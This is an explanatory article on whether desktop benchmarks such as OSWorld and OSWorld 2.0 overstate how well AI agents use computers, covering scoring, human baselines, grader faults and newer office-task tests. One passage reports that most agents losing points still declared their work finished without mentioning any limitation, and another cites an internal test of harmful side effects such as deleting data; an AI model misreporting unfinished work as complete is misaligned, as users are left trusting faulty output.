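# Do desktop benchmarks such as OSWorld overstate how well AI agents use computers?

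## How desktop benchmarks work and what "overstate" means

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. It uses everyday programs, such as browsers, spreadsheets and mail clients, through their graphical user interface (GUI), which is made up of windows, buttons and menus. Researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare these agents. The best-known desktop benchmark is OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions released in April 2024. OSWorld is a desktop task suite, meaning a fixed set of short office and system tasks in ordinary applications, each with an automatic check at the end.

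Since December 2025, the leading agents have completed a larger share of OSWorld's tasks than the people its makers tested. But models of the same generation do far worse than people at many video games, and at other software that keeps changing while the model thinks. Whether OSWorld overstates how well agents use computers depends on what the suite contains, how its makers score it, and which of two things "overstate" means.

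### The loop of a computer-use agent

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot, the user's instruction and some record of its earlier steps. It reasons about what to do next and outputs an action, such as a click at specific screen coordinates. Software called the harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and checks.

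*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed the loop in two open-source agents. In the first, Agent S2, a large model looks up similar past tasks and drafts a plan. At every step, a planner model then reads the latest screenshot and describes the next move in words, a smaller "grounding" model turns the words into coordinates, and the harness clicks or types. Another call to the large model compares the new screenshot with the intended effect. The second agent, GTA1, generates several candidate moves in parallel, and a judge model picks one. Many newer systems use a single general-purpose model for all of this.

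Model calls took up almost all of the agents' running time. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together accounted for about 3% of the total for Agent S2 and about 1% for GTA1. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each prompt included the history of all earlier steps. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or nearly 50 seconds per step, to create a user account with access to a single folder. It still passed, because nothing else on the desktop changed while it worked.

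### One OSWorld task from start to finish

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues give the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The virtual machine runs Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. They chose Linux largely for its free software and because Apple's licence terms were an obstacle to using macOS. Whatever the agent breaks, the testers can restore the virtual machine to a saved state before the next attempt.

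One task, which the research group Epoch AI uses to introduce the suite, is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Before the agent starts, a setup script restores the saved machine, copies a presentation onto it and opens the file in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues set up many tasks to begin in the middle of somebody's work, as this one does, because people tend to ask for help when a program is already open.

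The agent then gets the instruction and its first view of the screen. It can move the mouse, click, drag, scroll, type and press key combinations, and it writes these actions as short commands in the Python programming language. It can also answer WAIT, DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible. One way to do the slide task is to click the second-to-last slide in the side panel, hold Shift and click the last one, right-click, choose the command that duplicates slides, and save. Someone who knows the program needs only those five actions. An agent may need more, for example to scroll the panel to reach the last slides or to undo a misplaced click.

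Grading begins when the agent sends DONE or FAIL, or when it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions or model responses allowed per task. A script first prepares the machine, for example by bringing a window to the front or saving an open file. It then collects the data the check requires and runs the grader, the program that decides whether the agent completed the task. For a spreadsheet task, the grader compares the finished file with a reference copy. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, it searches the browser's cookie store.

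Xie and colleagues also describe the procedure mathematically. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes files and settings that the screen does not show. The agent receives a partial observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, which leads to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. Only at the last step does the agent receive a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the computer's final state or, for an impossible task, on whether the agent sent FAIL. Since a few graders award fractions, the published OSWorld score is an average of task rewards, but in practice it is close to the share of tasks completed in full.

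This procedure doesn't measure how the agent reached the final state. An agent earns the same mark whether it duplicates the slides with five clicks, takes forty detours or changes the file with a Python script, provided that the final file is right. An agent that selects both slides correctly and then runs out of steps earns nothing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *OSWorld-Pro* that, on a long task, an agent scores zero whether it fails at the first of nine subgoals or at the ninth. They had annotators label agents' runs step by step, and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes spent more than 50 steps on actions irrelevant to any subgoal, even in runs where it completed all of them. A check of the final state doesn't detect these extra actions unless they spoil the result.

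### The 369 tasks

Xie and colleagues collected their tasks from help forums, tutorials, how-to sites and video courses, and adapted 84 of them from earlier benchmarks. Thirty tasks are impossible by design, usually because they require a feature the program lacks.

| Software | Tasks | Impossible tasks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system (terminal, files, settings) | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 |
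| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 |
| Several applications together | 101 | 1 |
| Total | 369 | 30 |

An agent that answered FAIL to everything would therefore score about 8%, which matters when reading the earliest results. Most recent runs cover 361 tasks. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, the other eight need a Google Drive account and often fail during setup, and testers may leave them out.

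The tasks are short. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest sequence of human actions for each, and Epoch AI puts the median at six. A typical six-action task is to fill the background layer of an image with green, with the image already open in GIMP. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. Marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet takes 104. Wang and colleagues count an average of 1.34 applications per task.

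People took a median of 111.94 seconds per OSWorld task, although a good number of tasks took them 15 minutes or longer. Epoch AI suspects that people spent much of the time on these longer tasks learning unfamiliar programs. OSWorld was still demanding by the standards of its day. Similar testers took a median of 35 seconds on tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of website tasks.

### Scores since 2024

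In the first tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 12.24%. GPT-4 was given an accessibility tree instead of screenshots. This is a text list of buttons, fields and labels that the operating system keeps for screen readers and similar aids. Models given only screenshots completed at most 5.80%.

XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, then revised it. About ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported faults, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some graders rejected correct work. The corrected release, OSWorld-Verified, came out on 28 July 2025, and current OSWorld scores refer to it. Accounts differ on how much the tasks themselves changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mostly repaired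 graders and changed the instructions only when necessary. According to Epoch AI, the update affected most of the instructions, and XLANG Lab has altered about a tenth of them since.

The scores below for July 2025 to August 2026 come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a 7 August 2026 copy of the OSWorld team's workbook of verified results.

| Date | Who or what | Step budget | Score |
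|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | People | none stated | 72.36% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading a text listing of the screen | 15 | 12.24% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 150 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
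| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |
| November 2026 | openJiuwen agent with Claude Opus 5 (outside the leaderboard) | 100 | 93.5% |

Agent S3 was the first system on the leaderboard to pass the human score, by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. Claude Fable 5 had a single attempt and worked from screenshots, with no separate channel for running code. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which led the leaderboard in August 2026, is a framework that could run code as well as click. The highest score comes from *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, for which Huawei's openJiuwen Team (2026) ran the 361 tasks itself with its own harness. The model the team used scored 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent under the same nominal budget.

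These scores are not directly comparable, partly because they depend heavily on how many steps an agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Still, 42.9% is more than three times GPT-4's result under an equally tight limit, so longer budgets explain only part of the rise. The July 2025 revision probably explains some more of it, since correct work that the old graders rejected now earns credit. The climb from 12% to around 90% is too large to be luck, but a gap of two or three points between leading models could be. Most leading entries rest on one run, and when developers repeated runs, the standard deviation was 1.5 points over ten runs of a simpler version of Agent S3 and 2.2 points over two runs of Holo3.

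### The human baseline

The 72.36% is a human baseline, the score of people on the same tasks, and it depends on who those people were and how the researchers tested them. Xie and colleagues recruited computer-science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before, so the figure measures how well capable beginners do. Someone who edits images in GIMP every week would presumably do better on the GIMP tasks, but the study did not include such people.

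It is also unclear whether the students failed the other 28% of tasks for lack of skill. If unfamiliar software had been the main obstacle, one would expect lower scores on the specialist tools, but scores varied little by type of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. Epoch AI guesses that the errors came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, weak motivation and faulty tasks. One instruction begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. A student who could do both would still have failed by choosing the wrong reading. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair.

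The comparison also mixes two versions of the test. XLANG Lab took the human score of about 72% from the original study, which used the 2024 tasks, while today's agents take the corrected ones. If the corrections helped agents by removing unfair failures, they would help people too, so the human score on the current release is probably higher, though we don't know by how much.

The comparison does not account for speed. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a 2025 agent that took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, a job they expect a person with introductory computer experience to finish in under 30 seconds. The score formula has not changed since then, and a pass after 12 minutes still counts the same as a pass after 30 seconds.

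"Above human" here therefore means only that agents complete more of these tasks than beginners completed of an earlier version, without accounting for time. In a newer benchmark covering several operating systems, *OS-Omni* (2026), whether agents beat people depended on the system. Its human testers also had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. They scored 74.6% on Linux, where three frontier models beat them. The best model scored 25.6 points below people on macOS and 33.5 points below them on iOS, the iPhone's operating system.

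### Two senses of "overstate"

Calling a benchmark score inflated can mean that the agent got credit for tasks it did not complete. It can also mean that the score is correct for the benchmark's own tasks but is a poor guide to how well the agent will do elsewhere.

A little notation keeps them apart. Let *s* be the reported score, *p* the share of the suite's tasks that the agent truly completed, and *q* the share it would complete of some other set of tasks that matters to the reader. Then

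*s* − *q* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*).

The first bracket is measurement error, and the second is a difference between kinds of task. Perfect graders would eliminate the first but not change the second. Losing a video game is no evidence that an agent failed to duplicate the slides.

One OSWorld task shows the first sort of error. A spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. Epoch AI reviewed the whole suite and found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. But some errors lower scores. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five web, workplace and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these verdicts, 15.3% were wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected valid work and otherwise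 because the task was broken.

If that rate held for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld, about two of the 14 points it lost would be due to faulty tasks. The true number could well be higher, because faulty tasks account for a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. But Qian examined only failures, so the audit gives no estimate of how many passes were false, which is needed to judge whether the benchmark overstates agents' ability.

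The second claim is harder to test because it depends on which other tasks one has in mind. Epoch AI reads a near-perfect OSWorld score as showing that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs. On that reading, the second bracket is unlikely to be large. A reader who takes the same score to mean that AI now uses computers better than people do is inferring much more from it. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an opinion piece from a startup, blames this second reading on earlier benchmarks, arguing that nearly all of them offered mostly static environments with clean text descriptions and small sets of permitted actions. The point about static environments fits OSWorld, at least for the office tasks that make up much of the suite. The other two points do not, since OSWorld's agents have the whole mouse and keyboard, and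 several of the best work from screenshots alone.

A lower score on another benchmark does not settle the question by itself. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, where the average task involves 3.45 applications, but the new tasks may be harder for people as well as agents. The same is true of OSWorld 2.0, a separate suite of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. A reversal would support the second claim, with agents doing better than people on one kind of task and much worse than similar people on another. This is why the comparison with video games has attracted so much interest.

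### How desktop tasks differ from games

Games are one kind of interactive, open-ended task. In these tasks, the software responds or changes throughout, and no short, fixed procedure leads to the goal. They differ from the tasks in a desktop benchmark in six ways, though each has exceptions.

Length is the easiest to measure. The median OSWorld task can be done in six actions, while a game can require thousands. If an agent got each action right 99% of the time and could never repair a mistake, it would finish a six-action task 94% of the time and a 600-action task about once in 400 attempts. Real agents do notice and correct errors, so this calculation exaggerates the difference, but it illustrates why a weakness that hardly affects a short task can ruin a long one.

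A mistake does more harm when the agent can't reverse it. Office programs have an undo command, so a wrong menu choice is usually harmless, but sending an email or overwriting a file may be irreversible. In many games a fall or a wasted resource can't be undone, although some let the player return to a saved position.

Tasks also differ in whether the screen changes by itself. In the slide task, the presentation stays the same until the agent acts. Web pages and slow programs take time to load, which is why the WAIT action exists, but the screen soon stops changing. In an action game, opponents keep moving whatever the player does.

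Whether a task requires precise timing is separate from whether the screen changes by itself. A progress bar moves by itself but doesn't require the user to act at a particular moment, as jumping over a gap in a game does. Agent S2 took nearly 50 seconds per step, so it could create a user account but could not have made the jump, even if it had chosen the right key every time. Not all games test speed, since chess and other turn-based games don't require quick actions when played without a clock.

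Agents have an advantage on the desktop because the software is familiar. LibreOffice, Chrome and GIMP have years' worth of manuals, forum answers and video tutorials, and Xie and colleagues drew their tasks from this kind of material. Developers can also train models on recordings of people using these programs, and XLANG Lab attributed much of the leading models' success in 2025 to these recordings. A new game has no such material, though a famous old one may have many guides and walkthroughs.

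The last property is the clarity of the goal. An OSWorld agent receives a written request that a definite final state satisfies, although the wording can sometimes be read in two ways. A game's final goal may be just as clear, such as reaching the last level, but the player may still have to work out what to do in the next minute. In some games the player also has to discover the rules.

These properties often occur together. A new, fast action game differs from the slide task in almost all of them, so an agent could fail because it is slow, doesn't know the rules or plans poorly over a long stretch. A turn-based puzzle with unknown rules is also unfamiliar but has no time pressure. Running the same game twice, first paused while the model computes each move and then live, changes only the time pressure.

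## The view that high desktop scores reflect real skill

The simplest reading of the OSWorld scores is that agents can now do ordinary office work on a computer. People who hold this view argue that the tasks resemble the work people want done, and that the leading models can now do this work through the interface, without writing code. They need not claim that an agent can do everything a person can. In the notation above, they take *q* to be the share of everyday office jobs that an agent would complete, and expect it to be close to *p*, the share of the suite's tasks that it actually completed.

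### Everyday tasks

Reviewers at Epoch AI found OSWorld's tasks generally relevant to real-world work. They thought its use of Linux and LibreOffice was probably not a major issue, although far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office and the exact steps differ. *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, makes a similar case for slides, arguing that presentations matter in offices and schools and require many kinds of operation.

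Early agents did badly on desktop tasks. OpenAI released its first computer-using agent as Operator in January 2025. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was far below human performance.

Some users say agents have become good at routine computer work. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026), an education consultant, describes regularly having Claude manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business admin in the Chrome browser. After the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Furze judged computer use to be mostly solved, but said this was not artificial general intelligence. Tae Kim, a newsletter writer, had found agents slow and clumsy in 2025. A year later, Kim (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* that Astra easily handled the basic financial spreadsheet tasks Kim needs.

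Reports from two satisfied users can't establish what most people want from an agent or how often it succeeds. Furze also does a lot of work through Claude Code, an agent that runs commands and edits files directly, so this account doesn't separate skill with the interface from skill with code, as a controlled test can.

### The Artificial Analysis office tasks

The best evidence for this view is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. The company had set out to build a benchmark, but the top models scored so close to the maximum that it published its findings instead.

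The test has 52 main tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. For each one, the agent gets a short written brief and some files in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. In the company's simple illustration, the agent has to enter the June total in cell C5 of a table of office supplies. It takes a screenshot, clicks the cell by its coordinates, types 200, presses Enter and ends the task. A grader then checks that C5 in the saved file shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

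The actual tasks take longer. Most allow 120 turns, or 170 if the agent has to deliver a second file, and all have a two-hour limit. Fifteen of the agent's 17 tools operate the browser, for example by clicking, scrolling or switching tabs. Another runs several browser actions in a single call, and the last ends the task. The agent cannot open the files directly, and it isn't given an accessibility tree or any of the document's text. The web page's source code wouldn't give it a spreadsheet's cells either, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image. The agent therefore has to read the figures off the screen and make its changes with clicks and keystrokes. By contrast, some of the highest-scoring agents on OSWorld could run code as well as click.

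GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. All four ran at their maximum reasoning setting.

| Model | All 52 tasks | 50 tasks, leaving out two that involve following a line | Computed minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | 1.5 |

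These are partial scores, which average the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent met. Most OSWorld tasks are scored all or nothing, so the two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable. An agent that got nine out of ten items right on every task would score 90% here but might not complete any task in full. The distinction hardly matters for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned essentially every point on 50 of the 52 tasks.

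The grader applies fixed rules, so it gives the same file the same mark every time. It contains no AI model that a plausible-looking document could fool. It also checks that the rest of the file is unchanged, which catches some damage that a looser check would miss. However, a grader of this kind can detect only the faults its makers thought to look for.

The times in the table are also much shorter than those of the 2025 agents. Artificial Analysis calculated the table's times by dividing the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model generates) by the model's output speed. This calculation leaves out other delays, such as waiting for a page to load, so a user would wait longer.

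### Is clicking still a bottleneck?

To measure how much the interface hinders an agent, Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks without a browser. The models received the same briefs and files, along with three tools: one for running code, one for viewing images and one for finishing. Some briefs referred to actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and the company left that wording unchanged.

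The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. The difference had to be small because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. The 98% score is therefore stronger evidence than the small difference that clicking no longer prevents these models from completing office tasks. The comparison does help explain the remaining errors. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points in the browser only on the two line-following tasks, so any gain it made with code must have come from them. It evidently understood at least part of what those tasks required but had trouble doing it from the screen.

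The interface had a much larger effect on cost. Using code instead of the browser cut the cost of an attempt from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5. The saving was larger on a separate set of 25 banking tasks, about 80% for Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Those tasks gave the agent a median of ten source files and allowed it between 350 and 900 turns. The growing prompt history that slowed the 2025 agents may be part of the reason for the saving.

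An agent that writes code is therefore usually the better choice for someone who has the files. Clicking is most valuable in software that other programs can't connect to, such as some old company portals. The Artificial Analysis tasks simulate this situation in Office by withholding the files, but Office is probably better designed and documented than many such portals.

### Misread screens and unreported errors

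The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which both involve following a drawn line. These tasks account for all of Claude Opus 5.5's lost points, more than 90% of GPT-6 Astra's and more than 80% of those lost by Terra and Sol. Opus earned only about half of the available points on the two tasks, a figure calculated from rounded scores.

Opus's 98% therefore depends partly on how few of the suite's tasks require following a line. If a quarter of the tasks had required it, and Opus had done equally badly on all of them, its score would have been about 87%. Someone who works with flowcharts or wiring diagrams might run into this weakness every day, though someone who mostly edits text and tables may never notice it.

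Weaker models had trouble reading the screen too. Artificial Analysis examined why seven models lost points, and misreading accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Such errors, which made early agents look clumsy, are therefore no longer the main problem, at least in Office, but agents can still misread a number and enter the wrong one in a cell.

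Agents rarely told the user about such errors. The prompt asked them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. That figure excludes attempts that earned full marks, so it is not the rate of false reports across all attempts. It also does not imply that the models were hiding anything, since a model that has misread a 6 as an 8 may have no reason to doubt its work. But the user still receives a faulty spreadsheet with an assurance that it is finished, and has to check the whole file to find the error.

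Running the task again only partly helps. For Terra, Luna, Haiku and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. The rest were on items it got right at least once, so repeated attempts could help if there were a reliable way to pick out the correct one, but the agents' own reports would be a poor guide.

This is consistent with the claim that agents can do office work, but it weakens the claim that people can leave them to do it unchecked, which a high average score might seem to support.

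### Attempts to write harder tasks

A score of 98% may only mean that the tasks were easy. During development, Artificial Analysis tried to make them harder by revising tasks until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts where agents had gone wrong. None of these methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models by how well they used the browser.

This is better evidence for the view than the score alone, because testers looking for weaknesses in how the best models operate Office found none that made a usable test. They could presumably have lowered the scores by adding more lines to follow, but that would have tested eyesight more than browser use. They also searched only within office work, so their result is weak evidence about whether harder tasks exist in other kinds of software.

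### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

Developers make broader claims. Kim reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing on Astra that the model could "really do anything a human can do with a computer without an API". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send commands to another. Brockman meant that Astra can use software that lacks one by working through the screen, as a person does.

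In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model the world's best for computer use and lists jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and troubleshooting problems that appear on screen. In OpenAI's demonstrations, the model filled in a US income tax form, formatted a legal document and worked in Power BI, Microsoft's program for charts and business data. Most of these are the kinds of tasks the view is about, but OpenAI chose the examples and notes that the clips are edited excerpts.

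OpenAI's test results are more informative. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model locates specific items in screenshots of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% without extra tools, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the finding that accurate clicking is no longer the main difficulty. But OpenAI also reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's use of the word "anything".

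A week after the launch, OpenAI's second *GPT-6 Astra* post, written for business customers, described a test for harmful side effects such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. The test is internal to OpenAI, which chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

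Some of OpenAI's customers use Astra where there is no API. In a customer story from November 2026, OpenAI describes how Shield, a company that makes software for IT service providers, built agents that work through old web portals on behalf of technicians. This use is closer to Brockman's claim than spreadsheet editing is. But companies publish customer stories to win customers, and they tend to leave out the failures.

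OpenAI is also training its models on specialised software. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (6 October 2026) announced a collaboration with Ironclad, which makes contract management software. Ironclad is the first of a few software companies that OpenAI plans to work with. The two companies identify difficult and valuable contracting jobs and turn them into tasks for training and evaluating models. OpenAI wants the models to learn a company's business rules, carry out multi-step procedures, and check that the result meets the original requirements.

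The collaboration suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider computer use solved, despite what Brockman said at the briefing, since the company describes specialised software as its next goal. If a model does well in Ironclad after training on Ironclad's workflows, that shows agents can learn a professional program, which would be very useful to the people who work with it, but not that they could manage a program they weren't trained on.

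### Moving and unfamiliar software

The case that high scores reflect real skill is strong for office work in well-known programs, but office tasks don't test two of the differences between desktop work and games. One is software that changes by itself. MiMo-V2.6-Pro took a calculated 60.4 minutes per task, about 40 times as long as Astra. It lost no marks for the delay itself, but it might have in a program that kept running while it worked.

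Artificial Analysis's new tasks also don't test agents on unfamiliar software, since they use Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which are among the most thoroughly documented programs in the world. Some evidence suggests that new rules alone don't always stop the best models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. But those games wait for the player's next move and have far simpler controls than a professional program.

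## The view that the tasks are too short and self-contained

XLANG Lab, which made OSWorld, argues in a June 2026 paper on its successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, that high accuracy on suites of short tasks "overstates real progress". Its example was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld. The lab accepts that the model completed those tasks, but objects that they rarely involve more than one or two programs and that each stands alone, whereas a real job often consists of many connected steps. In the notation above, it expects *q*, the share of real workflows an agent would complete, to be much lower than *p*.

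Other researchers have made a similar complaint and built *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 100 long, repetitive tasks, such as filing an expense report from a folder of receipts. The work grows with the number of receipts, and the agent has to divide it into steps by itself. XLANG Lab, by contrast, left out tasks that are long only because they repeat, since it wanted the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another.

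### The design of OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (clicks, keystrokes, commands and so on) per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. The software includes office applications, video editors, and programs for music notation and engineering design. About a third of the tasks need only one program. In one of these, the agent must rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a 3D design program.

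The lab runs 31 websites for the benchmark, many of them imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack and online banks. Running its own sites lets the lab avoid the website changes that broke tasks in the first OSWorld, start every attempt from the same state, and inspect the result afterwards. The lab can also send the agent a new email or chat message in the middle of a task. If something is unclear, the agent can question a simulated user, which is a language model given a few facts about the task. In the first OSWorld, agents were told not to ask questions.

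At the end, graders check the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Some checkpoints count more than others. Entering a name correctly may earn a little credit, while getting the fact on which the whole task depends right earns much more, according to a talk by Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, wrote up the talk in September 2026. Most checks follow fixed rules. A language model grades the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and those checks account for 11.53% of the total score.

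About 90% of the tasks, which the lab presents as authentic professional work, came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field by reading tutorials and documentation and trying out the software, and took ideas from forums and their own daily work. Only a small fraction of the tasks came from interviews with practitioners. Yuan acknowledged that the suite doesn't cover the specialist software used in medicine, law and finance. The human times are approximate, because two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints.

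### An expense claim in 493 steps

In the lab's main example, an academic asks the agent to claim expenses for attending NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and giving a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is open in a word processor, and an inbox, a bank account and the expenses website are open in browser tabs.

The agent first reads the policy because it could not guess the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference flights. It then searches the inbox for receipts. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99, and the agent has to pick out the total. At step 139 it opens an old expense report, the only place with the academic's employee number and cost centre. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions for travel and compares the charges with the receipts. It writes a short Python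 script to assemble three attachments, fills in five expense lines and submits the claim at step 492. An email can also arrive during the task with information that changes the claim.

This run earned a partial score of 0.76, but zero under all-or-nothing scoring, because the agent entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department would probably send the claim back, but correcting it would take much less time than preparing it from scratch. The zero therefore understates how much work the agent saved, and the 0.76 makes the claim sound closer to acceptable than it was.

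### Full completion and partial credit

Besides the partial score, the benchmark reports a binary score, which Epoch AI defines as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. These were the main results in June 2026, with a budget of 500 steps:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
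| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |

The first three models could take several actions per step, and Sonnet 4.6 took one.

A binary score can be low even if an agent rarely goes wrong at any one point in a task. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent passes each with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability *r*²⁷, which is about 58% if *r* is 98% and about 25% if *r* is 95%. In the second case, the agent could fail three tasks in four while earning a partial score of 95%.

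The agents' errors in the June test did not occur independently at each checkpoint. If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, its partial score, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. It completed one in five, which would have required a partial score of about 94% if checkpoints were independent. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks. The tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points to its partial score, so it averaged about 43% on the rest.

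One reason for the clustering may be that a single mistake, such as misreading the expenses policy, can fail several checkpoints at once. Another is that some tasks are much harder for agents than others. Stanford's AIMS Lab fitted a simple model to 1,835 OSWorld 2.0 results from eight agents. In this model the probability of success is

P = σ(θ − *z* + *c*),

where θ is the agent's ability, *z* is the task's difficulty, *c* adjusts for the test conditions and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tried it on the others. Given one success and one failure, the model assigned the higher probability to the success about 94% of the time. Some of these predictions are easy, because a task that has defeated every agent so far will probably defeat the next one too. But the model could not have done so well if the agents had failed at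 random.

Because of this clustering, a partial score can't be converted into a binary one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, yet Opus completed about six more tasks.

Strict scoring also magnifies grading errors. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejected good work 1% of the time, a perfect agent would get credit for only 76% of the tasks. In one task, which involved helping a student with a US visa form, Opus 4.7 detected that the student's financial certificate showed $12,000 although the programme cost $18,000. It requested a new certificate from the simulated user, checked it and submitted the form. It still lost marks, which XLANG Lab attributes to a fault in how the grader standardised answers. When labelling the agents' runs, the lab suspected some mismatch with the grader or the test environment in about 40% of Opus 4.7's runs and 43% of GPT-5.5's. Many of those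 runs would have failed anyway, so the effect on the scores is unclear, but the binary scores at launch were probably somewhat too low.

### Why the agents failed

Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. On the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Both completed 16.7% of tasks that take 90 to 137 minutes, but only about 5% in the next group. Neither they nor the two weaker models in the comparison completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take between 163 minutes and six hours. With only 17 tasks, though, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them about one time in six.

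Length is less able to explain the results on the shorter tasks, since the agents failed at least three-quarters of them. Only about nine tasks take a person under half an hour. Five models averaged a partial score above 70% on just one of those nine, and below 30% on four. XLANG Lab points to demands that people manage with little effort, such as closing a pop-up that moves or checking an edited image by eye.

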